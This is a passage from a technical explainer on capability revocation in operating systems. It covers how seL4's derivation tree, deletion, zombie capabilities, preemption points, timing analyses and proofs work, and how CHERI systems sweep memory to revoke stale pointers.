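3. If P has a badge, Q has the same badge and is not itself an original.

If any condition fails, Q becomes a sibling of P. The test also identifies grandchildren and later generations, because smaller regions of memory lie inside larger ones. The end of the third condition covers a server that mints the same badge twice. The two capabilities look identical apart from their marks as originals, and neither should be able to revoke the other.

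### Cutting off the indexer again

Take the file server from the EROS example, with its editor and indexer as clients. In seL4 the server creates one endpoint and mints a capability with badge 1 and another with badge 2. It keeps both and sends a copy of the first to the editor and a copy of the second to the indexer. The indexer gives a copy of its own to a helper program. The server also shares a page of memory with the editor. The list might then look like this:

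| Entry | Holder | Capability for | Address | Badge | Original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first program | untyped memory | 0–128 KB | – | yes |
| 2 | memory manager | untyped memory | 0–64 KB | – | yes |
| 3 | file server | endpoint | 4 KB | none | yes |
| 4 | file server | endpoint | 4 KB | 1 | yes |
| 5 | editor | endpoint | 4 KB | 1 | no |
| 6 | file server | endpoint | 4 KB | 2 | yes |
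| 7 | indexer | endpoint | 4 KB | 2 | no |
| 8 | helper | endpoint | 4 KB | 2 | no |
| 9 | file server | page | 8 KB | – | yes |
| 10 | editor | page | 8 KB | – | no |
| 11 | another manager | untyped memory | 64–128 KB | – | yes |

To cut off the indexer, the server calls revoke on entry 6:

1. The kernel tests the next entry, 7. It is for the same endpoint, has badge 2 and is not an original, so it descends from entry 6. The kernel deletes it and links entry 6 to entry 8.
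2. Entry 8 passes the same test, and the kernel deletes it too.
3. The next entry is now 9. It is for a page, so it can't descend from an endpoint capability, and the loop ends.

The helper loses its access even though the server had no record of it, and the editor is unaffected. The server still has entry 6, so it can reverse the revocation by sending the indexer a new copy.

Revoking entry 3 would delete entries 4 to 8 and cut off every client. Revoking entry 2 would delete entries 3 to 10 and stop at entry 11, because its addresses lie outside the manager's region. If the indexer called revoke on entry 7 to cut off its helper, nothing would happen, because entry 7 is not an original.

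The server has to revoke before it deletes. If it deleted entry 9 without revoking first, the editor's copy of the page capability would stay in the list with a new parent, the memory manager's entry 2. The lecture slides *Capabilities in seL4* (Cock, 2015) show the children of a deleted capability getting a new parent in this way. The server could then no longer take the page back from the editor, and the memory manager could do so only by revoking everything else in the region as well.

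If a client such as the indexer started sending a message before the server revoked its capability, that message may still be waiting at the endpoint afterward. Deleting a capability clears the endpoint's whole queue only if the capability was the last one to that endpoint. To remove that message, the server should also call a separate seL4 operation that cancels waiting messages with a particular badge.

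### Why B cannot revoke C

An untyped memory capability can have many generations of descendants. A program can split its region and give part of it to a second program, which can split that part again, and each program can revoke the capabilities derived from its own. Endpoints and notifications, which are simple signaling objects, can have two levels below the original. The unbadged original can have badged children, and each of those can have copies below it. Pages, threads and most other objects have only one level below the original, so a copy of a copy becomes a sibling of the copy it came from.

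In *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities*, Jones (October 2015) asked seL4's developers why the kernel doesn't support multiple levels of derivation for most objects. In his example, threads A, B and C all have a capability for the same object. A gave B its capability, and B gave one to C. Jones wanted C's capability to be a child of B's, so that B could revoke it and anything C had made from it without affecting the capabilities A had given to other threads. In seL4 the capabilities of B and C are siblings, so B can delete its own but can't revoke C's, and it has no easy way to track the copies that C makes. Redell had wanted every distributor of capabilities to be able to revoke the ones it had distributed, which seL4 doesn't allow for most objects.

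The single level also restricts A. If A shares a page with three programs, their copies are all at the same level under A's original, and revoking the original cuts off all three. To cut off only one, A needs access to the CNode that holds that program's copy, and even then the program may have made another copy elsewhere. Otherwise A has to revoke all the copies and share the page again with the other two. So the derivation tree allows selective revocation for endpoints and untyped memory, but only total revocation for ordinary objects.

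B has some ways around this. If the object is an endpoint, A can mint a capability with a new badge directly into B's CNode. B then has an original and can revoke the copies it gives to C. For other objects, B can supply the memory for C's CNode and destroy that CNode to end C's access, but any copies C has passed on to other programs' CNodes will remain. B can also put a program of its own between C and the object, like the intermediaries in KeyKOS.

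The flat structure has one advantage that the designers did not mention in their replies. In the chains that Shapiro criticized in L4.sec, C lost its access if B revoked it or exited. In seL4, C's copy doesn't depend on B's, so C can go on working if B deletes its capability or crashes. C still depends on A and on whoever controls the untyped memory that the object came from, but passing the capability on doesn't add more dependencies.

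### The designers' reasons

seL4 had once allowed more levels. Jones had read about them in the doctoral thesis of Dhammika Elkaduwe, whose prototype supported up to 128, a limit that had caused no trouble in practice. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, remembered two reasons for dropping them. For some types of capability, the developers had run out of bits in which to store the depth. They had also not yet come up with any system that needed deep levels for anything other than untyped memory and endpoints, so they treated those two specially and kept one level for the rest. One level was enough for a server that manages capabilities on behalf of clients.

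Kevin Elphinstone, another of the designers, agreed and added that a model with zero, one or effectively unlimited levels would be elegant. A small maximum, set by however many bits happened to be free, would have caused unexpected failures when programs reached it. The developers also had to stop changing the kernel at some point so that they could verify it, whereas Elkaduwe's research didn't have that constraint. His use case had been running a modified Linux on top of seL4, but processors' own support for virtual machines now handled that better.

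Jones had also wondered whether two programs could communicate secretly if one could observe the other's failure to derive a capability at the maximum depth. He had no specific attack in mind, and the question doesn't arise with a single level of derivation.

Klein wrote that the result worked for everything the developers had tried so far, but "it lacks elegance and regularity". He still found Elkaduwe's regular deep levels appealing. He also mentioned an experimental version of the kernel with a "searchable" derivation tree that removed these restrictions. Adopting it would have meant redoing much of the verification, so the developers were waiting for a pressing reason or for funding.

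Neither seems to have arrived. The manual for version 15.0.0, dated 31 March 2026, still limits ordinary original capabilities to one level of derived capabilities, in the same words that Jones quoted from version 1.3. The shortage of bits is probably less of an obstacle than it was, since slots on 64-bit machines are twice as large, and HAL4 fits an eight-bit depth even into a 16-byte slot. The work of verifying a new tree better explains why the rule has lasted.

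### Sending a capability in a message

Most programs pass capabilities to each other in messages. The sender needs an endpoint capability with the grant right, and the receiver names an empty slot in advance. The kernel copies the sender's capability into that slot. The copy becomes a child of the sender's capability if that capability is an original, and a sibling if it isn't. If A sends a page capability to B, B sends it to C, and C sends it to D, all three copies are children of A's original. A can revoke all three, but B, C and D can each delete only their own copy.

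This causes a problem when A uses a badge to let B revoke the capabilities B passes on. If A mints the badged capability into its own slot and sends it to B in a message, A keeps the original and B gets a copy. B can use the endpoint but can't revoke what it passes on. To give B the original, A has to mint it directly into B's CNode or move it there. Untyped capabilities don't have this problem, because every copy counts as an original.

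The restrictions on copying also apply to sending capabilities in messages. A program can't send a reply capability, or an untyped capability from which it has already made objects. If a program sends a capability for the same endpoint that carries the message, the receiver gets only the badge, because it already has a capability for that endpoint and just needs to identify the one that was sent.

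### When the last capability goes

Deleting a capability usually only empties a slot and closes the gap in the list. If it was the last capability for its object, the kernel must also shut the object down, a step called finalization. An untyped capability for the surrounding memory doesn't count as a capability for the object. Since all the capabilities for one object are next to each other in the list, the kernel can check for others by looking at the two neighbors.

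Finalization depends on the type of object. The kernel cancels the messages waiting on an endpoint, whereas it suspends a thread and detaches it from any notification. In an exchange with Li (2021, *two questions about cteDelete of sel4 kernel 12.0.0*), Klein explained that once the last capability is gone, finalization must leave the object inaccessible and inactive, with nothing else in the kernel pointing to it. He called deletion and finalization "one of the most intricate algorithms in seL4".

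CNodes are the hardest objects to delete because they are tables of capabilities, some of which may be the last for other objects. Deleting a large CNode can take a long time, so the kernel must be able to stop partway. It replaces the last capability for the CNode with a zombie capability, which grants no access and records how many slots are left to clear. For a CNode with 16 slots, the zombie starts at 16. The kernel deletes whatever is in the last slot, lowers the number to 15, and continues toward the front. If the work is interrupted, the caller later repeats the call, and the kernel finds the zombie and continues from the recorded number. The kernel deletes threads the same way, but they have only five slots to clear.

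A table can also contain the last capability for another table, and CNodes can refer to each other in a circle. To avoid following such references forever, the kernel turns the last capability for an inner table into a zombie and swaps it with the contents of the inner table's first slot. It then deletes those contents and continues clearing the outer table. The inner table's only remaining capability is now inside the table itself, where no program can reach it.

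Li suspected a memory leak. Klein replied that there was none, because deleting a capability is meant to remove authority, not to recover memory. The inner table stays in memory until someone revokes the untyped capability it came from, and the kernel then finishes clearing it.

Li also asked whether a program could keep working if somebody deleted another program's capability for its CNode and the CNode became a zombie. According to Gerwin Klein (2021), that can't happen while the program still has a capability for its own CNode. The developers have proved that a zombie arises only when the last capability for a CNode is deleted. If other capabilities for it remain, the kernel only empties the slot.

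Deleting a program's capability table may not stop the program. Klein's guarantee covers only the table whose last capability was deleted, not the tables inside it. If the last capability for a running thread is in one of those inner tables, nothing causes the kernel to finalize the thread, so the thread will probably keep running. The safer way to stop everything is to revoke the untyped memory that the program and its threads came from.

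### Getting the memory back

seL4 has no allocation count to make old capabilities fail, so it has to remove every capability for the old objects before anyone can reuse their memory. The derivation tree allows it to find them.

For each untyped region, the kernel keeps a watermark showing how much has been allocated. Each new object goes at the watermark, which then moves up. Deleting an object doesn't lower the watermark, so a program that makes a hundred objects in a region and deletes ninety-nine still can't reuse their space. The watermark returns to the start only when no capabilities for anything in the region remain. It therefore helps if a memory manager gives each client a separate region, so that one client's long-lived object doesn't keep other clients' memory from being reused.

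The manager of a region takes it back by calling revoke on the untyped capability. The kernel deletes every capability derived from it, and finalizes each object when it deletes the object's last capability. Threads made from the region stop, and its CNodes lose their contents, including any capabilities for objects elsewhere. The manager can then retype the region into new objects. Old data may remain in memory after the revocation, but the kernel clears the whole region during the next retype, before anyone can read it through a new object.

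Revoking the untyped capability for a region of memory serves the same purpose as destroying a space bank in KeyKOS and EROS, and has the same limit. If a program in that region gave others copies of its capabilities for objects outside the region, those copies remain. Whoever has the untyped capability can always take the memory back, as Shapiro's rule about storage requires.

A copy of an untyped capability has its own watermark, so two programs could use the original and the copy to create different objects in the same bytes. The specification prevents this by marking the original as full when a program copies it. Only the copy can then create objects, until the holder of the original revokes the copy.

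A program can also revoke too much. If it keeps its untyped capability in a CNode made from that same untyped memory, calling revoke deletes the CNode and with it the capability that authorized the revocation, so the operation stops partway. Revocation also stops partway if it destroys the thread that called it. An example of this kind in Cock's slides ends with a process that "accidentally destroyed its whole world". Grosvenor and Walker leave it to programmers to arrange their memory so that neither case can arise.

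### Pages that a program has already mapped

As in EROS, revoking access to a page also means removing its mappings. EROS finds them through its depend table, whereas each seL4 page capability can record one mapping, consisting of an address space and the address where the page appears in it. When the kernel deletes the capability, it uses this record to find and clear the page-table entry. A program that wants the same page in two places needs two copies of the capability, which Jones notes is likely to make programs more complicated. The advantage is that the kernel can find every mapping by going through the capabilities, which it must do for revocation anyway.

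Revoking a page table removes its pages from the address space, but the program keeps its capabilities for those pages and can map them again through another table. To take the memory away, the owner has to revoke the original capability for each page or for the untyped memory that the pages came from.

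## How long can revocation take in seL4, and what has been proved about it?

Revocation in seL4 takes longer the more capabilities derive from the one being revoked, and the kernel doesn't limit how many there can be. Published timing analyses put a limit on how long an urgent task may have to wait while the kernel is busy, not on the total time a revocation takes. The machine-checked proofs establish that the kernel removes the capabilities its specification requires it to remove, but they don't establish how long this takes.

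Cutting off the indexer and its helper took two deletions. If the indexer had made 10,000 copies, revoking access would have taken 10,001 deletions, and only the memory available for slots limits the number of copies. Some deletions take much longer than others, because removing an object's last capability means shutting the object down, and revoking untyped memory can shut down thousands of objects. EROS avoids most of this work by changing an allocation count.

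### Stopping partway

seL4 runs with interrupts disabled, so a signal from a device has to wait until the kernel finishes what it is doing. If the kernel deleted 10,001 capabilities without a break, a network card or a motor controller would have to wait for all of them. Other kernels allow interrupts almost anywhere in their code. Blackham, Shi and colleagues, in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011), put the typical delay in such kernels at tens or hundreds of cycles, but nobody had yet formally verified one, because an interrupt can arrive in the middle of any change to the kernel's data.

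seL4 instead checks for interrupts at a few chosen places, called preemption points. Sewell, Kam and Heiser, in *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS*, describe how they work. For a revocation, the steps are:

1. The kernel finishes one piece of work, such as deleting a capability, and leaves its data consistent.
2. It reaches a preemption point. A setting determines how many of these it passes before it checks for an interrupt. In the version that Sewell and colleagues analyzed, the setting was five.
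3. If an interrupt is waiting, the kernel abandons the rest of the revocation, handles the interrupt and usually switches to another thread.
4. When the caller next gets to run, it makes the same system call again. The kernel looks up the capability afresh, repeats its checks and continues with whatever is left.

The kernel can continue the work of an interrupted call without keeping a record of the call, because the capabilities it has deleted are no longer in the list and the next attempt starts with the first one that remains. For a half-emptied CNode, the zombie capability records how many slots are left. When the kernel deletes an endpoint, the queue of waiting threads gets shorter as the kernel wakes them. It deactivates the endpoint first so that those threads can't rejoin the queue.

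Canceling the waiting messages that carry one badge requires more bookkeeping. In *Towards Verified Microkernels for Real-Time Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Blackham (2013) lists four things the kernel stores with the endpoint: how far the kernel has got in the queue, which entry was last when the work began, the badge, and the thread that requested the cancellation. If another thread asks to cancel a different badge before the first job is done, the kernel completes the first job before starting the second. It has to check every waiting thread, whatever its badge. A balanced tree would be faster but harder to verify, and an attacker could make a hash table slow by forcing collisions.

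Clearing memory for reuse can also take long enough to need interrupting. The kernel cannot quickly determine where it stopped by inspecting a half-cleared region, so Sewell and colleagues had to make it record its progress in another object.

### What the caller can rely on

Once revoke returns successfully, all the derived capabilities are gone. Until then, some holders may have lost access while others can still use the object. An interruption is invisible to the caller, which restarts at the same instruction, provided it gets to run again, as Klein explained in the exchange with Li.

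If the caller never runs again, the revocation stays unfinished and the remaining capabilities keep working, because the kernel has no thread of its own that could complete it. The caller might be suspended or destroyed, or higher-priority threads might take all the processor time. Another program with access to the same CNode can finish the revocation by calling revoke on the same slot. A system that depends on revocation should therefore give the task to a high-priority thread that its clients can't stop.

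On a single core, a server can also keep its clients from adding to the work of a revocation by having a higher priority than they do, because seL4 always runs the highest-priority thread that is ready. According to Blackham, other programs can't increase the work of a deletion once it has started, but this doesn't seem to hold for a revocation, which consists of many deletions. If the indexer runs during an interruption and still has its capability, it can make another copy. The revocation will delete this copy too, but will take longer.

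Programs that share a CNode also risk revoking the wrong capabilities. The kernel looks up the slot again each time an interrupted revocation restarts, so if another program has replaced the capability in the meantime, the restarted call would revoke the new capability's descendants.

An early specification of seL4 contained a related mistake, which *A Verified Shared Capability Model* (Boyton, 2009) describes. The kernel checked a thread's right to pass on a capability only at the start of the transfer. If an interrupt paused the transfer and somebody revoked that right before the transfer resumed, the kernel completed it anyway. The developers found the mistake while working on a proof, and fixed it.

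### How long other tasks have to wait

Blackham and colleagues calculated the longest time seL4 could take to respond to an interrupt. They divided the compiled kernel into short blocks of instructions and used a tool called Chronos to estimate the longest time each block could take on a particular processor. An optimization program then searched for the slowest route through the blocks. In the 2011 analysis, the first answer was more than 20 milliseconds, for a route the kernel could never take. The researchers excluded such routes by hand.

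| | Blackham and colleagues, 2011 | Blackham, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | ARM Cortex-A8, 800 MHz | ARM1136, 532 MHz |
| Longest system call, calculated | 1,634.8 µs | 332.4 µs |
| Delivering the interrupt, calculated | 104.7 µs | 23.2 µs |
| Longest response to an interrupt | 1.74 ms | 356 µs |
| Longest system call, measured | 305.2 µs | 101.9 µs |

Both columns are for a processor with its second-level cache turned off. With the cache on, Blackham's limit on the response time was 481 microseconds. The measured times are shorter partly because the processor models were conservative, and partly because it is hard to put a real processor into its worst state.

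None of these figures measures how long a complete revocation takes. The analyses assumed that an interrupt was already waiting, so they counted only one round of any loop that the kernel can interrupt. The results therefore do not depend on the number of copies to be revoked.

In 2011, seL4's longest system call deleted a pool that can hold up to 1,024 address spaces. The researchers also gave a limit of 492.1 microseconds for a "closed" system, but such a system avoids deleting anything at critical times, so this limit is of little use for a system that may have to revoke access at any moment.

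Blackham then added preemption points and changed several data structures, in work he and his colleagues first published in 2012. On the ARM1136, these changes reduced the limit for a system call from 3,851 to 332.4 microseconds. The slowest call was now a complex message exchange instead of a deletion. But one change probably made some revocations require more work in total. The old kernel could delete an address space by removing one table entry and leaving harmless stale references behind, whereas the new one had to clean up every mapping. The new design also doubled the size of page tables.

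Blackham's limit gives a rough ceiling for a simple revocation. If a capability has 1,000 plain copies, and interrupts arrive so often that the kernel deletes only one copy per attempt, each attempt takes no more than 332 microseconds and the kernel would spend at most a third of a second on the revocation. In practice it should take much less, since deleting a plain copy is far simpler than the slowest message exchange. The time other threads run between attempts is extra, and depends on how the designer sets up the system.

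### Which versions the figures cover

Both analyses used kernels with changes that the developers had not yet fully verified. Blackham, Shi and Heiser (2012), in *Improving Interrupt Response Time in a Verifiable Protected Microkernel*, estimated that verifying one change to how seL4 creates objects would take about nine person-months. In 2017, the verified kernel still lacked these changes.

Sewell and colleagues therefore analyzed the latest verified version, again on the ARM1136. Their tools found loop bounds automatically and proved them, whereas the 2011 team had entered them by hand. Several operations still took a long time, so the researchers recommended setting up systems to prevent applications from using them. They also rewrote one of the operations and verified the new version.

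There seem to be no comparable figures for newer processors. Gerwin Klein (2021) told seL4's mailing list that all the worst-case times in the kernel's settings were placeholders, because none of the boards it then supported had undergone a real analysis. For most ARM boards the value was 10 microseconds, far below Blackham's 332. Klein added that the right value depends on which operations a system allows. When asked about seL4's timing, Gernot Heiser (2022) still referred to the 2017 paper. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 whitepaper* describes seL4 as the only kernel in the open literature with a complete and sound analysis of its worst-case timing. Even if that is true, the old figures may not hold for a current version on a modern chip.

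### What the proofs establish

The central proof, of functional correctness, shows that seL4's C code does what its specification describes. A program called Isabelle/HOL has checked the proof, which is more than 200,000 lines long. The code therefore follows the specification's rules about which capabilities descend from which, and the list remains well formed even when an interrupt stops a revocation. A further proof shows that the compiled program matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

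The proofs also guarantee that every system call returns control to user programs. But a call that stops at a preemption point satisfies this guarantee even if most of the revocation remains to be done. The revocation is completed only if the caller gets enough processor time.

Sewell and colleagues list two more proofs, of integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that programs can't change anything without the authority to change it, and confidentiality means that they can't learn anything they have no authority to read. Both properties matter for revocation because removing a capability would achieve little if a program could get around the kernel's checks.

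Two simplified models of seL4 help to determine whether a program could regain access after losing it. In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone represent programs and objects as points in a graph and capabilities as arrows between them. They use a version of the take-grant model, a set of rules from the 1970s for how access rights can spread. They proved that seL4's operations are sufficient to keep groups of programs isolated from one another.

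Boyton extended the model to programs that share a CNode. If B and C share one, C can also use a capability that A gives to B, and deleting it from B's storage takes it away from C too. Boyton proved that if no chain of grant rights or shared storage connects two programs, no sequence of operations can connect them. So if neither B nor anything connected to B has a capability for a file, B can never get one. The test ignores the direction in which capabilities can travel, so it may indicate routes that don't exist.

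Boyton's guarantee holds only while the programs and objects involved continue to exist. After a deletion, the kernel may create a new object in the same memory, and the old and new objects are indistinguishable in the model. KeyKOS and EROS use allocation counts to tell such objects apart.

Both models treat revoke as a series of removals. Boyton leaves out how the kernel chooses which capabilities to remove, because that doesn't affect whether authority can spread. A kernel that missed one of B's copies could therefore still satisfy both models, so the proof of functional correctness has to rule out this error.

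### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. If a fault changed a bit in a capability table, a program might gain access that nobody had given it.

The proofs also don't rule out every hidden way to communicate. A program that has lost its last endpoint might still signal to a partner by slowing down a cache that both use. *Time Protection* (2018) explains that the proof of confidentiality covers all the machine state that the kernel touches, but not state hidden from the kernel. At the time, formal methods could not prove that a realistic system had no timing channels.

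The proofs also apply to a system built on seL4 only if its exact combination of processor and settings has been verified. In 2017 the proofs covered only the ARM version, and work on x86 was under way. The developers have since verified versions for 64-bit x86, RISC-V and 64-bit ARM, though not all to the same depth. As of 2025 they had not verified any multicore version.

### Several cores, several kernels

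On a single core, the kernel handles one call at a time, so no program can copy a capability while the kernel is deleting another. seL4's multicore version preserves this with a lock that lets only one core at a time into most of the kernel. But higher priority alone no longer lets a server keep its clients from running, so a client on another core can make copies between two attempts at a revocation. The kernel may also have to make other cores discard their cached address translations, since a program could otherwise continue to use a page it has lost.

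Revocation becomes harder still if each core has its own kernel and its own capability tables. Suppose A's capability is on kernel 1, and B's copy is on kernel 2. A revokes all copies derived from its capability just as B sends one to C on kernel 3. Kernel 2 deletes B's copy and reports that it is done, but the copy for C is still in transit. Unless the kernels coordinate, C receives a working capability after A has been told that no copies remain. Two overlapping revocations can cause a similar problem if one reports success before the other has finished work it depends on.

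Barrelfish, a research system from ETH Zurich and Microsoft Research, runs a separate kernel on each core and borrows its capability model from seL4. Its original design used a two-phase commit for changes that all cores had to agree on, such as revoking memory. One core asks the others whether they can accept the change, and tells them to make it only if they all agree. This prevents conflicting changes, but a single revocation must wait for two rounds of messages. Barrelfish's designers overlapped many operations so that more could finish in a given time.

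SemperOS divides a machine's cores into groups, each with its own kernel. To revoke a capability, a kernel marks it and its descendants so that they can't be passed on, and sends requests to the other kernels to mark any descendants they hold. It deletes the capabilities only after the others have replied, so it doesn't report success before revocation is complete. In the designers' simulations, revoking a capability shared by two kernels took about twice as long as revoking one within a single kernel. Applications ran at 70 to 78 percent parallel efficiency on 640 cores with 64 kernels. These results are encouraging for ordinary workloads, but a long chain of copies that passes back and forth between kernels would need many more messages.

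## How does CHERI revoke pointers scattered through memory?

CHERI systems revoke pointers by searching for them, because CHERI, unlike seL4, has no list of a capability's copies to follow. After a program frees some memory, the operating system goes through the program's memory and registers, finds every capability that points into the freed region, and clears its validity tag. The program's memory allocator can then safely reuse the region.

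CHERI's designers built revocation mainly to protect C and C++ programs from their own bugs. A program may free an object, keep a pointer to it, and use that pointer after the memory holds a new object. Attackers have exploited such errors for years, and *MMU-based Revocation* (Kurd and Mazzinghi, 2026) cites a recent case in the Chromium browser. So the allocator, the library behind C's malloc and free, usually does the revoking, and other parts of the same program hold the pointers it revokes.

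### 128 bits and a hidden tag

On a 64-bit machine, a memory capability takes up 128 bits. Half of them hold the address it points to, and the other half, according to CTSRD-CHERI's *CHERI capabilities*, hold compressed metadata, including the bounds and permissions such as read, write and execute. The validity tag is stored separately, with one tag for every aligned 16 bytes of memory.

Under the draft standard from RISC-V International (2024), software receives one or more root capabilities at startup, which typically cover all of memory and carry every permission. All other capabilities derive from these, through instructions that can narrow the bounds or remove permissions but cannot expand either. If a program tries to widen a capability, the result has no tag. The hardware also clears the tag if a program overwrites even one byte of a stored capability with ordinary data.

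An early version of CHERI used 256-bit capabilities and stored both bounds in full. The present format saves space by storing bounds somewhat like floating-point numbers, so they are exact to the byte for small regions and coarser for large ones.

When a program requests 64 bytes, the allocator returns a capability whose bounds cover only those bytes. Any capability the program derives from it must stay within those bounds. The kernel can therefore identify which allocation a capability came from using the capability alone, however many times the program has copied it.

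### Why CHERI has no table of capabilities

In EROS, capabilities refer to entries in a protected object table, so changing an entry disables all copies of a capability at once. CHERI could have used such a table, but Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues explain in *Cornucopia* that programs use capabilities far more often than anyone revokes them, so most of the lookups would be wasted. The extra step was acceptable in EROS, but a CHERI program uses a capability every time it reads or writes memory, so a lookup could add a second memory access each time.

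CHERI doesn't record ancestry either. *Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2024) gives performance and compatibility with modern processors as the reasons. Without such a record, revoking one branch of a delegation tree takes additional software. An allocator has the simpler task of revoking everything derived from one allocation, and the capabilities' bounds are enough for that. A capability with narrower bounds must descend from one with wider bounds, and the allocator keeps capabilities that span the whole heap, the area from which it supplies memory.

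A capability's bounds do not record who granted it. If two parts of a program hold identical capabilities for the same 64 bytes, a sweep that revokes one also revokes the other, so this form of revocation is total. Redell's program D, which received the same right from both B and C, would lose both copies.

### From free to reuse

Suppose a program has 64 bytes at address 4,096. It keeps one pointer to them in a list and another on its stack. It has also made a third pointer, narrowed to a 16-byte field that starts at 4,128. The program now calls free:

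1. The allocator checks that the pointer it received is valid and points to the start of a live allocation. It puts the 64 bytes in quarantine.
2. It sets four bits in the revocation bitmap, for addresses 4,096, 4,112, 4,128 and 4,144.
3. Once enough memory is in quarantine, the allocator asks the kernel for a sweep. In the 2024 experiments, this happened when the quarantine exceeded a quarter of the heap and contained at least 8 megabytes.
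4. The kernel scans the program's memory. For each capability it finds, it looks up the lower bound in the bitmap. If the bit is set, it clears the capability's tag. All three pointers stop working.
5. The allocator clears the four bits and makes the 64 bytes available again.

One bit for every 16 bytes comes to 8 megabytes of bitmap for each gigabyte of memory.

In step 2 the allocator has to look up the original bounds of the allocation, because the program might have called free with a pointer that starts at 4,096 but covers only 16 bytes. If the allocator used that pointer's bounds, it would set only the first bit, and the pointer to the field at 4,128 would survive the sweep.

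The validity tag lets a scanner distinguish pointers from other data with certainty. On an ordinary processor, a pointer looks the same as an integer with the same value, so a scanner has to guess which it has found, and a wrong guess could corrupt the program's data.

A sweep resembles garbage collection, in which a language's runtime finds and recycles objects that a program can no longer reach. A garbage collector has to follow pointers from object to object to find which ones are still in use. But the kernel already has a record of what the program has freed, so it can test the capabilities in any order.

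The kernel skips pages that it knows contain no capabilities. On the processor used for Cornucopia, it checked the remaining pages with a special instruction that read the eight tags for each 128 bytes without loading the data, and it skipped any 128-byte block with no tags set.

The allocator must keep its own capabilities so that it can reuse the memory. These capabilities carry a special permission that exempts them from revocation, and malloc removes this permission from every capability it gives to the program.

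### Why the kernel tests the lower bound

A capability's address can lie outside its bounds. C programs often move a pointer past the end of an array, for example when a loop finishes, and move it back before using it. CHERI lets such a pointer keep its tag if it doesn't go too far out of bounds, but refuses any access outside the bounds.

Another object, B, might start directly after the 64-byte object, A, at address 4,160. A loop could then leave a pointer to A holding the address 4,160. If the kernel tested the address each pointer holds, it would mistake this one for a pointer to B. After the program freed A, the sweep would miss the pointer, and the program could later move it back and access whatever had replaced A. If the program freed B instead, the sweep would disable a pointer to A that was still in proper use.

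The lower bound prevents both mistakes. The allocator initially set it to 4,096, and the program can only raise it to another address within A. Researchers have formally verified this property for Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor. Because the program can raise the bound, as it did for the field at 4,128, the allocator has to set all the bits for the object, not just the first one.

### Sweeping while the program runs

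CHERIvoke, the first of three related designs, stops the program for the whole sweep. This is simple because no capability can move while the kernel is searching, but a program with a large heap has to wait a long time. CHERIvoke was a feasibility study that predicted the design's performance from measurements on x86 machines, which have no capabilities, and considered only pointers in the program's own memory.

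If the program keeps running during the sweep, capabilities become the "moving targets" that Redell described. Suppose the kernel has swept page 1 but not yet page 9. The program loads a stale capability from page 9 and stores a copy on page 1. The kernel then sweeps page 9 and finishes, but the copy on page 1 still works.

Cornucopia, the second design, deals with this by tracking stores. The CHERI processor of the time could interrupt a program that tried to store a capability on a chosen page, a feature intended to keep capabilities out of some shared memory. Cornucopia's kernel turns on this interrupt for each page just before sweeping it. If the program later stores a capability there, the kernel marks the page as changed and allows the store. After the first sweep, the kernel stops all the program's threads, scans their registers and sweeps the changed pages again. In the example, this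 second pass would find the copy on page 1.

The program and the kernel can also write to the same memory location at the same time, so the kernel clears a tag only if the capability hasn't changed since the kernel read it. If it has changed, the kernel leaves the page for the second pass.

Cornucopia's pauses are much shorter than CHERIvoke's, but its second pass repeats a lot of work because storing any capability marks the page as changed, even though most programs rarely load a dead pointer, let alone copy one. The designers tried adding another sweep before the pause, but this hardly reduced the number of changed pages. In 2024, Filardo and colleagues called the strategy "likely a dead end".

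### Stopping stale capabilities at the load

Cornucopia Reloaded, the third design, uses a load barrier, a technique borrowed from garbage collectors. If the program tries to load a capability from a page that the kernel hasn't swept, the processor interrupts the program and the kernel sweeps that page before the load continues.

In Reloaded, the processor uses generation bits to detect which pages the kernel has already swept. Each page has one in its page table entry, and each processor core has one too. If a page's bit differs from the core's, loading a valid capability from that page causes a fault, but loading ordinary data does not.

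Suppose all the bits are 0 before a sweep:

1. The kernel briefly stops the program's threads. It scans their registers and the pointers that the kernel itself holds for the program, and changes the cores' bits to 1. It doesn't change the page table, so every page now has the wrong bit.
2. The threads resume. One of them tries to load a capability from page 9 and is interrupted because the bits differ.
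3. The kernel sweeps page 9, changes its bit to 1 and repeats the load. If the capability was stale, the program gets it without a tag and can't use it.
4. Meanwhile, a background thread sweeps the other pages and changes their bits.
5. The sweep ends when every page's bit is 1. The next sweep will change the cores' bits back to 0.

With the generation bit, the kernel changes each page-table entry only once per sweep. With a simple flag on each page, it would have to change each entry twice, once to block loads and once to allow them again. It would also have to make the cores discard their cached copies of the entries at the start of the sweep.

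In Reloaded, a program's registers never hold a pointer into memory that was in quarantine when the latest sweep began. The initial pause removes these stale pointers from the registers, and the load barrier keeps others from getting in. A program can only store a capability that is in a register, so it cannot put a stale pointer back on a page that the kernel has already swept. The kernel therefore needs to sweep each page only once, and the number of unswept pages can only fall, however many capabilities the program stores. If two threads sweep the same page, the result is the same as if one had.

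For single-threaded programs, the initial pause usually lasts tens of microseconds, but the later interruptions also take time, and a program that follows many pointers may be interrupted many times.

### Pointers held by the kernel

The kernel needs most of the pointers that programs pass to it for only one system call, such as reading from a file, but it keeps some for longer. For example, a program that asks to be told about an event may supply a pointer for the kernel to return when the event occurs. The kernel also saves the registers of every thread that isn't running, and these may contain pointers. If the kernel gave back a saved pointer without checking it, a capability could reappear after the sweep that should have removed it.

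During the pause, the kernel waits for the program's system calls to finish or makes them stop early, then runs separate code for each part of the kernel that stores pointers. It can't simply sweep its own memory, because that memory contains capabilities from many programs and it is hard to match each one with the right bitmap. In Cornucopia, the kernel also canceled any request the program had made to read data into freed memory in the background.

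Filardo and colleagues describe Reloaded's version of this scan as "inelegant and invasive". A system call that takes a long time to stop can lengthen the pause considerably. They suggest keeping the stored pointers on pages protected by the load barrier, so that the kernel could check each pointer when it needed it.

Sweeps cover one process at a time. A capability has meaning only within one process's address space, and CheriBSD, the research version of FreeBSD on which Cornucopia runs, doesn't allow capabilities in files that processes share through memory. For compatibility, it tolerates some other sharing, such as memory a process shares with a copy of itself. The version of Reloaded that the designers tested in 2024 had bugs in handling pages that appear at more than one address. By publication, they had fixed these bugs or listed them for correction.

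Programs can also get address space from the kernel and give it back without using malloc. Cornucopia did not protect against stale pointers to such memory. Cornucopia Reloaded added a second quarantine in the kernel for these addresses, which prevents their reuse until a sweep has removed any capabilities for them.

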